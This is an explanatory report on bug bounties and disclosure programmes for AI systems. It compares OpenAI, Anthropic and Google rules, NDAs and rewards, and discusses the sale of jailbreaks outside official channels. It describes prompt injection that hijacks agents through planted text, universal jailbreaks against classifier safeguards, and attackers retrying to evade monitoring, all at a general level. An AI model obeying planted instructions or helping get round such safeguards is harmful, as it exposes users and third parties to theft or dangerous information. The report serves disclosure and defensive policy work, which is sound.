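# Bug bounties for AI systems and the sale of model vulnerabilities outside official channels

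## What a model vulnerability is, and what its finder can do with it

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws in a company's products, provided the reports meet the company's rules. Software firms have run bounties for many years. Developers of AI models now run them too, and a few pay for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give output its safeguards exist to block. Ordinary software does not have this kind of flaw. Some people report the jailbreaks they find, and some offer them for sale. It is still unclear how large that trade is, who takes part in it and whether higher bounties would shrink it. The answers depend a good deal on the kind of flaw being offered.

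Security specialists call conditions that may lead to a harmful incident a "vulnerability". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 systems for reporting AI problems, uses the broader term "flaw" for any conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a safety or security policy, even if nobody intended harm or has yet been harmed. A model vulnerability is such a flaw in an AI model or its safeguards.

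### From report to fix to publication

Much of the vocabulary comes from software security. The fullest recent guidance is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The guide takes its definition of a bug bounty from the US standards body NIST, which describes it as a way of paying people who report mistakes in software that an attacker might be able to use. This definition is about software, and a jailbreak doesn't fit it well.

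A vulnerability disclosure programme is an official channel that takes reports but doesn't pay for them. An order requires US civilian agencies to have a disclosure policy, but Security Magazine explained that it did not create a federal bug bounty and that each agency decides whether to pay. According to CISA, a good policy tells outsiders what they may test and how to report. It also offers safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action or close accounts over good-faith testing. Staff then triage the reports, checking which are valid, new and serious.

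Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately, allowing a limited time for a fix, and then publishing. CERT, the vulnerability centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes it as a process for reducing attackers' advantage while the flaw is being repaired. Most vendors accept a limit of about 90 days, according to TechTarget, though researchers disagree about what is reasonable. A limit is necessary because secrecy protects users only until someone else finds the same flaw. For similar reasons, CISA and its partners advise against "silent fixes", which customers never hear about, and against blanket non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid participants to reveal their findings.

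A bug in Google's account recovery system was reported, fixed and made public in 2025. A researcher known as brutecat had found a way to uncover the phone number behind a Google account, which took about 20 minutes for an American number. A criminal who knows the number can try to take it over and then reset the account's password. Brutecat told Google on 14 April (The Hacker News, 2025), and Google at first rated the risk as low. On 22 May, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Patches Critical Vulnerability That Risked Exposure of Users’ Phone Numbers*, the company raised its rating to medium, put temporary protections in place and paid $5,000. By 6 June, 53 days after the report, it had removed the faulty recovery form, and the details became public after that. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the bug in the meantime.

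### Three kinds of flaw

An AI product is still software, with accounts, databases and web pages, and these can have ordinary software bugs that have little to do with the model. If a bug lets one customer read another's conversations, it harms the customer whose data leaks, and the company can fix it in its own code. When OpenAI (2026) announced a new bounty for safety problems in March 2026, it directed reports of bugs that give users access to data or functions beyond their permissions to its older security bounty.

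Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads to make the system act against its user. The danger is greatest with agents, AI systems that browse, send messages or take other actions on somebody's behalf. The victim is the person whose agent reads the planted text, who has done nothing wrong and may not notice the attack. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of prompt injection when the attack succeeds at least half the time and leads the agent to leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The model's developer and the firm that builds a product around the model share the job of fixing the problem. The developer can train the model to resist planted instructions, and the firm can limit what the agent may do without asking, but neither measure stops every attack.

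In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and any harm falls on other people, such as the targets of a fraud or a weapon that the model helped with. Many jailbreaks harm nobody. OpenAI's examples are a model using rude language or repeating information that a search engine would find. Universal jailbreaks are more serious. Each is a single technique that works on most harmful questions in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work testing safeguards with most of the leading developers, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges that a harmful project would need.

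A company that runs the model on its own servers can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model or adding a classifier safeguard, a separate model that screens prompts and answers and blocks dangerous ones. But there is rarely a faulty line of code to correct. Davies describes working with both OpenAI and Anthropic to fix a number of specific attacks, but the underlying susceptibility remains. OpenAI's 2023 bounty rules, quoted by TechTarget, excluded model safety issues on the ground that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", which is too broad given those fixes. Longpre and colleagues point out that a single flaw can also affect several companies' models, so a repair at one developer may leave the others exposed, and the finder has to notify each of them separately.

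### What the finder can do

The finder can report the flaw for pay if a bounty covers it. That condition matters more for jailbreaks than for ordinary bugs. OpenAI's public safety bounty, for example, excludes jailbreaks, although the company sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms.

The finder can also report it without pay, either to the vendor or through a coordinator such as CERT or CISA. In return he may get credit, or only see the flaw fixed. To report it, he has to know where to send the report and feel safe sending it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that neither is certain for jailbreaks.

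Anyone who knows about a vulnerability can publish it at any time, without warning, as CISA notes in *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, the order that required US civilian agencies to adopt disclosure policies. Publishing may expose the finder to legal trouble and give attackers a head start. Longpre and colleagues note that many jailbreaks go straight onto social media, "sometimes irresponsibly".

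The finder can also keep quiet. CISA concedes that some researchers never report because they fear legal reprisal. Others may want to keep using a jailbreak that a report could put an end to.

The finder's remaining option is to sell. An exploit is working code or a method that takes advantage of a flaw, and an exploit broker is a firm or person that buys exploits from finders and resells them, usually to governments. Brokers want zero-days, which are flaws the vendor does not yet know about. A finder therefore cannot easily both sell to a broker and report to the vendor, since the report destroys most of the exploit's value to the broker. The remaining buyers are criminals, who may want the exploit for theft or, in the case of a jailbreak, may just want a model that answers requests it would otherwise refuse.

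The sale of the same flaw can be legal, grey or criminal, depending on who the buyer is and what the seller knows of the buyer's plans. Selling to the vendor, which includes accepting a bounty, is plainly legal. In a grey sale, the exploit goes to a broker or a government agency that keeps the flaw secret in order to use it. The seller generally breaks no law as long as he respects export controls and sanctions, but the product's users stay exposed and he may never learn who ends up with his work. The sale becomes criminal when the seller knows or intends that the buyer will use the exploit to break into systems, steal or defraud, because the law can then treat him as an accomplice.

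Jailbreaks fit this scheme badly. A jailbreak may be only a few paragraphs of text. Probing a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave say, but that is a breach of contract and not necessarily a crime. Whether selling the text is an offence would probably depend on what the buyer wanted from the model and how much the seller knew, and the answer will differ between countries.

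### How bounties reached AI

Carnegie Mellon set up the CERT Coordination Center in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted the early internet. Relations between vendors and the outsiders who found their bugs were antagonistic at first. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) traces bounties and agreed disclosure periods to that conflict. Bounties let researchers earn money from their findings, and disclosure periods gave companies time to fix bugs before the public heard about them. CyberScoop reported that the US Defense Department and the General Services Administration had launched their own bounties by 2017. Commercial platforms were also running programmes for other organisations by then. They included HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which were both later involved in AI bounties.

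The idea of extending all this to AI dates from 2018, when researchers studying malicious uses of AI asked whether existing bounties would come to cover AI, whether vendors should pay for AI-specific exploits, and whether a government or charity could pay where no vendor would. In 2020 another group recommended that developers try out "bias and safety bounties" as an alternative to people exposing flaws in public or selling them. The group anticipated the objection that some AI problems have no ready fix, and answered that a developer might still pay for the information because users are better off knowing where a system fails.

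Twitter made the first attempt the following year, inviting outsiders to look for harms in its image-cropping algorithm in a contest that ran for a week from 30 July (Twitter, 2021). The prizes came to $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021), and the winning entry showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes scoring as the hardest part, because the criteria had to be concrete enough to compare entries and broad enough to cover very different kinds of harm. Twitter kept the contest strictly separate from its security bounty, where a bias report would not count as valid. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) described AI bounties to that date as largely about fairness and bias.

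OpenAI (2023) opened its bug bounty on 11 April 2023, with Bugcrowd handling the reports and rewards from $200 to $20,000. The rewards were for flaws in the company's systems. BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* reproduced OpenAI's examples of safety issues that it would not pay for, starting with jailbreaks. OpenAI wanted those reported through a separate form. It would pay for a problem with prompts or answers only if the problem also had a verifiable effect on the security of a covered service.

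In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as cybersecurity or CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. Invited researchers would test an unreleased safeguard system, and a jailbreak would count as universal only if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no technology company at the time had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output. That looks slightly wrong, because Anthropic's announcement mentions an existing invite-only bounty for safety issues in its public models. The new parts were the focus on universal jailbreaks and the early access to unreleased safeguards.

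Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios that many developers' bounties specifically excluded jailbreaks, and that people in the field broadly accepted that every deployed model was "jailbreakable to some extent". If so, a developer that paid for every jailbreak would keep paying indefinitely, which may be why Anthropic chose such a narrow definition.

### Three claims about the trade

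Bounties are based partly on the idea that a finder who can earn money from a report has less reason to sell the flaw or misuse it. To conclude from this that underpaid security researchers are selling jailbreaks that AI developers should have bought, we would need separate evidence that people sell jailbreaks, that the sellers are security researchers, and that low bounties are the reason.

Sales are the easiest use to check because sellers have to advertise. In June 2026 the security firm ZeroFox reported a forum user's claim that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram, and IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* covers research that also identifies Telegram as a place where jailbreaks are sold. An advertisement does not prove that anyone paid or that the prompt worked.

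No one can show that the sellers are security researchers without identifying the people behind the accounts. IT Brew's article calls the sellers "threat actors", a term for people who attack or defraud others online. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the research the article covers, says that jailbreaking began as a niche community interest. People who took it up as a hobby may never have thought of reporting what they found.

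The claim about low bounties requires further evidence that sellers knew a bounty covered their jailbreak, could have claimed it, and turned it down because someone else paid more. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that designing incentives to find safety flaws after a model's release should be a high priority, and that could be good advice even if no security researcher has ever sold a jailbreak.

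## What the leading developers pay for and what they exclude

The claim that low bounties drive people to sell jailbreaks can apply only to jailbreaks that a bounty covers. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer money for one rare kind, a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer a set of dangerous questions about biology. They pay only people they have admitted in advance and who have signed an NDA. Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks. Someone who finds any other kind of jailbreak can usually report it but has little reason to expect money.

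### Flaws in OpenAI's systems

OpenAI runs three bounty programs. The oldest, the Security Bug Bounty, opened in 2023 with a maximum reward of $20,000, although OpenAI's rules on Bugcrowd gave $200 to $6,500 as the normal range for a vulnerability. The company raised the maximum to $100,000 as one of the security measures that accompanied its *Security on the Path to AGI* (26 March 2025). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* described the increase as part of a plan to have outsiders find the most serious flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure and products.

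OpenAI's next increase, on 2 November 2026, mostly affected the tiers below the maximum. The base reward for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now reach $30,000, while the maximum for exceptional findings remains $100,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). For flaws rated medium or above, the middle of the range is now, on average, over four times as high as before. OpenAI also promised to apply the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for, and to make up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days.

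The $172,000 figure is the $100,000 maximum reward multiplied by three bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* lists a multiplier of 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature, 1.15 for a high-quality report, and a loyalty bonus for researchers in the highest of five tiers. The exact total of $171,925 implies that the loyalty multiplier is also 1.15 (100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 171,925). Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI gave the figure as an illustration and has not paid it to anyone.

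OpenAI's other example is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Clubic reports that the reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which is the $30,000 base with the same three bonuses. With only the report-quality bonus, it would be $34,500. A newcomer who finds a serious bug in an old feature should expect something like $34,500.

OpenAI paid Parameter Labs $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats, according to Punto Informatico. The same outlet gives reading other users' messages as an example of the exceptional finding that could earn up to $100,000 under the old terms. The flaw Parameter Labs found may have differed from that example in ways that matter to OpenAI's graders. Still, the rules set only a maximum and let OpenAI decide the actual amount, so they are better evidence of what it has promised than of what it pays.

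None of this money is for jailbreaks. OpenAI put the exclusion in its Bugcrowd rules under a line in capitals telling readers to stop and not to skim. It still gave safe harbour to researchers who studied model problems within the policy, and it said it might "in some very limited cases" reward academic research on model safety or on the disclosure of training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

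The security rules also limited what finders could publish, though they did not require an NDA. As is usual in coordinated disclosure, finders had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team cleared them for release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of the report.

### Hijacked agents and the 50% rule

OpenAI created the Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for harms that do not count as vulnerabilities under its security programme. The main category is agents, which covers prompt injection, agents carrying out forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's own website, and other agent behaviour that could plausibly cause material harm. OpenAI also accepts reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason, and of ways to get round account bans and controls against automated use.

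OpenAI pays at most $7,500 for reports of abuse and safety risks, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn that amount, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear fixes. The maximum is low compared with that of the security bounty, even though a hijacked agent can leak a user's e-mail just as a database bug can.

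*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post, calls OpenAI's requirement that a prompt injection work at least half the time far too high a bar, because a flaw that works only once can still do substantial damage. The objection is especially strong for instructions planted in text that many agents read. If 10,000 agents read a web page and its hidden instructions succeed with 5% of them, the attacker has hijacked 500 agents with an attack that falls well short of OpenAI's threshold.

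OpenAI probably has this rule to make triage easier. If an attack works half the time, a tester who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works one time in twenty, five tries give a 23% chance, and the tester will find it hard to tell a real but unreliable flaw from a fluke, or to know whether a fix has worked. More tries would solve most of this, and a company that owns the model can easily run them. OpenAI may also apply the rule less strictly than its announcement suggests. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes programme terms under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the result is serious enough and the researcher shows that it was not a one-off.

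Jailbreaks are out of scope here too. OpenAI may reward flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Jailbreakers would struggle to meet the second condition. They can describe the prompt that worked, but they cannot see the training data or the classifiers, so they can rarely say what the company should change.

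### What a Bio Bounty entrant does and signs

The Bio Bounty, the OpenAI programme that pays for jailbreaks, began as a series of temporary challenges. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got GPT-5 to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened on 23 April, kept the $25,000 prize, cut the list to five biological questions and dropped the prize for using several prompts.

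On 9 July 2026 OpenAI turned the challenge into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The higher reward applied to GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on 27 July, and it applies to GPT-5.6, the first model in the ongoing programme.

Applicants must already have a ChatGPT account and submit a short application giving their name, affiliation and relevant experience. OpenAI accepts applications on a rolling basis. For the April round, it also invited people from a vetted list of trusted biological red-teamers. According to the forum post, that round required "experience in AI red teaming, security, or biosecurity", which a talented hobbyist might not be able to document.

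Accepted participants sign an NDA. Under the April terms, it covers all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications with OpenAI, so participants can disclose very little, even if they win nothing. After they sign, OpenAI gives them access to a separate platform for the programme.

The task in April was to find one prompt that would get all five questions answered from a clean chat without triggering moderation. A prompt fails if it has to be rewritten for each question or relies on earlier messages. Triggering moderation is presumably disqualifying because it would give OpenAI a chance to notice a real attacker and block them.

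In April, OpenAI offered the full reward only for the first complete success. It could also make smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion, and a second finder, or someone who got four answers out of five, had to rely on those. The July announcement keeps the discretionary awards and no longer mentions a first finder, but OpenAI does not promise in it to pay several people.

The $50,000 for a successful entrant is high by the standards of OpenAI's other programmes. It is more than the new base reward for a critical flaw in ChatGPT, and close to what the one-click account takeover would earn with every bonus. So OpenAI doesn't value all jailbreaks below software bugs, though it pays for only one very specific jailbreak.

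### Anthropic pays more for a narrower target

Anthropic's top reward for a jailbreak has risen every year. It was $15,000 in 2024 and $25,000 in a short programme that ended on 18 May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The current figure is $35,000, according to the forum post and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March.

The scope has narrowed over the same period. The 2024 programme covered cybersecurity, but by 2025 Anthropic had dropped it and was asking for jailbreaks that could enable misuse on CBRN topics. The current programme covers biological threats. A researcher with a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons could have sought $15,000 in 2024 but has no clear claim to the current $35,000 reward.

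The attack targets Constitutional Classifiers, a system that applies a list of principles about what content the model may and may not produce. The system is part of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a set of security and deployment measures for its more capable models. In May 2025 Anthropic invited researchers to test an unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When that programme ended, Anthropic moved the researchers to a new one on Claude Opus 4.

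Applicants to the current programme fill in a form and, if accepted, receive an invitation on HackerOne. Anthropic then gives them free access to a version of its most advanced model with the live classifiers attached, for authorised red-teaming only. It also gives them the set of harmful biological questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer. They can submit reports at any time, and one of the programme's stated aims is to find out whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks.

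Anthropic pays for jailbreaks on a sliding scale, using an unpublished internal rubric to grade how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. It pays only for jailbreaks that reveal substantial amounts of harmful information, and pays the full $35,000 for one that is both new and universal.

Developers pay according to how universal a jailbreak is because a harmful project needs many good answers, as Davies explains in the point about recipes. Someone with twenty questions could get most of them answered with a single universal jailbreak. With narrow jailbreaks, he would have to find a new one for each question and risk being noticed each time. A universal jailbreak is also more valuable to pass on, because the next person can use it for a different project without understanding how its finder arrived at it.

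Anthropic's scale pays more for detailed answers because a model whose safeguards have been bypassed may still give an answer that is vague, or wrong in ways a novice would not notice. Such an answer may look alarming but add nothing to what a search engine would find. If Anthropic paid a flat sum for any forbidden output, it would receive many answers like this. The scale also gives researchers some reason to submit partial results, whereas an OpenAI entrant with a near miss has to hope for a discretionary award. However, nobody outside the company can check the grading.

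### What Anthropic's participants may say

Under the programme's long-lasting NDA, participants may disclose that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They may not disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express permission. They must also keep the questions, classifier details, models under test and other participants' identities confidential. Anthropic may use, store, share and publish the submitted data indefinitely, with no further obligation to the person who produced it.

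Anthropic's rules for ordinary software flaws are much more open. On 7 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) stopped taking reports through its vulnerability disclosure programme on HackerOne and sent researchers to its public bug bounty instead. In the bounty policy of the same date, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish their findings, but asks them to coordinate the timing and wait for its written confirmation. It also promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

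Someone who breaks into Anthropic's website can therefore expect to write about it eventually, but may have to stay silent permanently about breaking its classifiers. One argument for this difference is that a software fix usually makes the published details harmless, whereas details of a blocked jailbreak may still help someone build a variant or attack another company's model. Researchers disagree about whether that justifies an NDA with no end date.

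Anthropic's security bounty requires a working proof of concept and pays only the first person to report a flaw. The only sum in the policy text is $100, for minor cases such as a report that leads the company to describe a risk in its documentation. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and Anthropic asks people to e-mail them to a separate address.

These rules forbid researchers from making payment a condition of disclosure, and only unconditional reports qualify for safe harbour. OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules contained the same requirement. It is a sensible defence against extortion, but it also bears on the choice between reporting and selling, because researchers must disclose a flaw before they know what the company will pay. If the company then decides that the flaw is minor or that someone else reported it first, they have nothing left to bargain with.

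### Reporting a jailbreak to Anthropic without an invitation

People outside the paid programme can use a public form. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) invites anyone to submit a universal jailbreak that extracts information about biological threats from its models. It does not mention payment.

Anthropic opened this route on 22 May 2025, at first for jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public forums. The current wording covers any jailbreak the sender has identified. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the form included a specific biological-weapons question that the model had to answer for a submission to count, and Anthropic promised to contact the sender within seven days if the submission succeeded. The route is useful for getting a dangerous jailbreak closed, but someone who wants to be paid for it would do better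 to apply to the private programme first.

Anthropic has a newer HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models. It opened the programme after making the model available worldwide again on 1 July 2026. Anthropic says US export controls on the model were lifted the day before. It also published a draft scale for rating the severity of the jailbreaks. Its announcement mentions neither a reward nor an NDA. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* calls the programme a bug bounty, which normally implies payment, but gives no amounts. Researchers would be wise to treat it as unpaid until Anthropic states otherwise.

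What counts as a cyber jailbreak depends on what the classifiers are supposed to stop. Anthropic intends to block all requests for material such as ransomware, malware and tools for hiding an intrusion. Until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts, it also blocks activities that attackers could misuse but that are routine for professionals, such as writing exploits, testing a client's network and bug bounty work. Researchers who want Fable 5's help in finding flaws for someone else's bounty could therefore run into the same safeguards they are invited to test through this channel.

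Anthropic is not looking for prompts that only get harmless requests past the classifiers. It set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so getting one through does not unlock anything dangerous. It also excludes tricks that reveal the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives its model, because it publishes those instructions itself.

### Google's AI bounty

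Google's programme resembles OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty more than either company's jailbreak programme. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, Google prioritises reports of AI systems that take harmful actions on an attacker's behalf or leak a user's sensitive information. For example, the programme covers a calendar invitation that makes the recipient's AI do something the recipient never intended. Google also pays for reports of some phishing attacks and of attacks that steal complete, confidential model parameters or deny other users access to an AI service.

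Google's reward depends on the type of flaw and the product, with a maximum of $20,000. A flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, a research and note-taking tool. Google does not pay for jailbreaks or other ways of getting a model to produce content that violates its policies, or for hallucinations, where a model makes things up. The forum author thinks Google should make an exception for dangerous information.

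| Programme | Scope | Top reward | Who may take part | NDA | Jailbreaks | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Flaws in OpenAI's systems and products | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Public | No; earlier rules required clearance before publication | Excluded in the earlier rules | November 2026, Pogorelec |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacking, proprietary information, account integrity | $7,500 | Public | No separate NDA announced | Excluded | March 2026, OpenAI and SecurityWeek |
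| OpenAI Bio Bounty | OpenAI's set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Yes | Universal only | July 2026, OpenAI |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Constitutional Classifiers, biological questions | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Yes | Universal, paid by detail and accuracy | March 2026, Anthropic |
| Anthropic security bounty | Infrastructure and code | No maximum in the policy | Public, subject to sanctions law | No; coordinated disclosure | Excluded, reports go to an e-mail address | May 2026, Anthropic |
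| Anthropic public form | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | None mentioned | Anyone | None mentioned | Accepted | March 2026, Anthropic |
| Anthropic cyber channel | Cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 | None mentioned | Security researchers | None mentioned | Accepted for review | July 2026, Anthropic |
| Google AI bounty | Harmful agent actions, data leaks, model theft | $20,000 | Not given | Not given | Excluded | 2026, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* |

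### The case for excluding jailbreaks

OpenAI originally excluded jailbreaks because they are not discrete bugs. It said that dealing with them "often involves substantial research and a broader approach", so it wanted the reports to go to the people who train the models. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes the Safety Bug Bounty as giving a similar reason for excluding disallowed content, that it is "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes".

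Some fixes are quick, however. ThreatCluster reports that Anthropic responded to one vulnerability in Fable 5 with a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to exploit it. That figure covers only a technique Anthropic already knew about, and it doesn't show how well the classifier works when the finder rewrites the attack. But patches for ordinary software also close one known route, and companies pay for the reports that lead to them.

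The argument is also hard to defend as a general rule because OpenAI itself pays for prompt injection, which has no complete fix, and now pays $50,000 for certain jailbreaks. A more convincing reason is that the supply of jailbreaks is endless, and someone would have to read and test every report, including the many about harmless output. OpenAI limits the number of reports by paying only for universal jailbreaks in one dangerous field and admitting only experienced people.

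Some serious jailbreaks fall outside these programs. None of the three companies advertises a price for a universal jailbreak for fraud, or for a reliable one that yields a single dangerous recipe. Even a finder with a biological jailbreak may be unable to tell what it is worth to Anthropic, because Anthropic shares its test questions only with people it has accepted, and they have to sign the NDA to join. The finder may therefore give up the right to publish the jailbreak before learning whether it qualifies.

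## How AI bounties differ from software bounties

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish detailed rules on AI flaws, but most companies that sell AI products have published nothing about whether they want such flaws reported. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors to find out which reports they accept.

### What 264 vendors accept

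The researchers took their sample from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, merging entries so that each company counted once. They left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they searched bounty platforms, the standard file where websites list security contacts, and the wider web, then checked the company's own site.

No reporting channel was found at 96 of the 264 companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty and 16% ran a vulnerability disclosure programme. The other 21 companies gave only an e-mail address or something similar.

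Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant passages of those 48 policies into 422 short units and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 randomly chosen units and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, so 0.816 is a good result. One researcher then coded the rest.

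The paper gives slightly different percentages in different places for some kinds of flaw, so the counts are safer to use. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
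| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Vendors readily accept reports of flaws that expose data or property they already protect, but they are much less willing to accept complaints about what the model wrote. Only 3 of the 11 policies that mention jailbreaks accept them.

The acceptance rate is based on only eleven companies, so a single company changing its policy would move it by nine percentage points. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may also accept AI reports in practice. Piao and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a coding tool whose policy does not mention AI flaws, but whose developers have fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. The researchers also could not see the rules of private programmes.

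The data stop in August 2025, and some are already out of date. OpenAI is listed among eight vendors that send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel, but it has since opened its Safety Bug Bounty and made its bounty for biological jailbreaks permanent.

Thirty-three of the programmes published rewards that apply to AI flaws. Twenty used the same price list for AI flaws as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No vendor's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for an ordinary one. On this evidence, companies that pay for AI flaws don't usually treat them as less important than ordinary flaws. But few of these companies accept jailbreaks, so the comparison almost entirely covers other AI flaws.

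In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, checked whether seven companies offered bounties for universal jailbreaks. Only Anthropic did. Google excluded jailbreaks, Meta limited its bounty to privacy and security problems, and OpenAI had given some safety researchers early access to its models without announcing any payment. The institute listed nothing for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

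The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June. By then OpenAI was also paying for universal jailbreaks, but no other company had started to. xAI paid up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws and explicitly excluded the behaviour of its models. The institute found no public bounty of any kind at DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu's current name), Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

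The index is inconsistent about Meta. Its summary praises the company because its "bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors", but the detailed grading sheet describes a programme limited to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data, with a top reward of $30,000. The grading sheet is probably accurate, since it is more specific and matches the 2025 comparison.

### Getting the same result twice

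Before a company pays for an ordinary software bug, an employee follows the finder's steps to confirm that they work. This is usually quick because software carries out the same instructions each time. Some bugs come and go, for instance because they depend on timing, but engineers can normally find the conditions that trigger them.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same jailbreak may get a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next, even if nothing has changed. Five vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI flaws. Meta said they "cannot consistently be reproduced".

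A prompt that works only some of the time is more likely to fail a test when a bounty requires answers to several questions. Suppose a prompt works 80% of the time on each of the five questions in OpenAI's biology challenge, and the results are independent. The model will answer all five in a single run only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even at 95% per question, almost one run in four will fail. A company that rejected such a prompt after one failed run would often reject a technique that an attacker could use by retrying.

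An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak that works every time. He can ask again until he has all the answers, and his main worry is that someone will notice the failed attempts. How reliable a jailbreak should have to be to earn a bounty therefore depends partly on the developer's monitoring. An unreliable jailbreak is a much smaller problem if the developer closes accounts after a few suspicious prompts than if nobody monitors the service.

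### Proving that a flaw does harm

A researcher who finds a way to read other customers' files can open two test accounts and use one to read the other's files. This harms nobody and leaves the company little to dispute.

The impact of a jailbreak is harder to demonstrate than that of a software bug. Eight vendors in the study excluded AI flaws because the flaws' impact was too hard to show, and Asana's policy rules out bugs with "no measurable security impact". Google rejected jailbreaks on the grounds that each one only "impacts a user's own session". That accurately describes the effect on Google's systems, but it leaves out anyone the user goes on to harm with the answer.

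To prove that kind of harm, the finder would have to show that the model's answer is correct and that it would help someone who could not have managed without it. Most people who are good at jailbreaking cannot judge a biology protocol. Even if they could, a complete proof would be a set of working instructions, which should not be in a bug report.

Anthropic grades jailbroken answers against a rubric. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company puts its questions to a version of the model that doesn't refuse and notes the details that recur in the replies. Graders then count how many of those details appear in a jailbroken answer. In one set of pre-release tests, which used 25 questions written by a biology expert, the company set the threshold for a harmful answer at half the detail that the unrestricted model gave.

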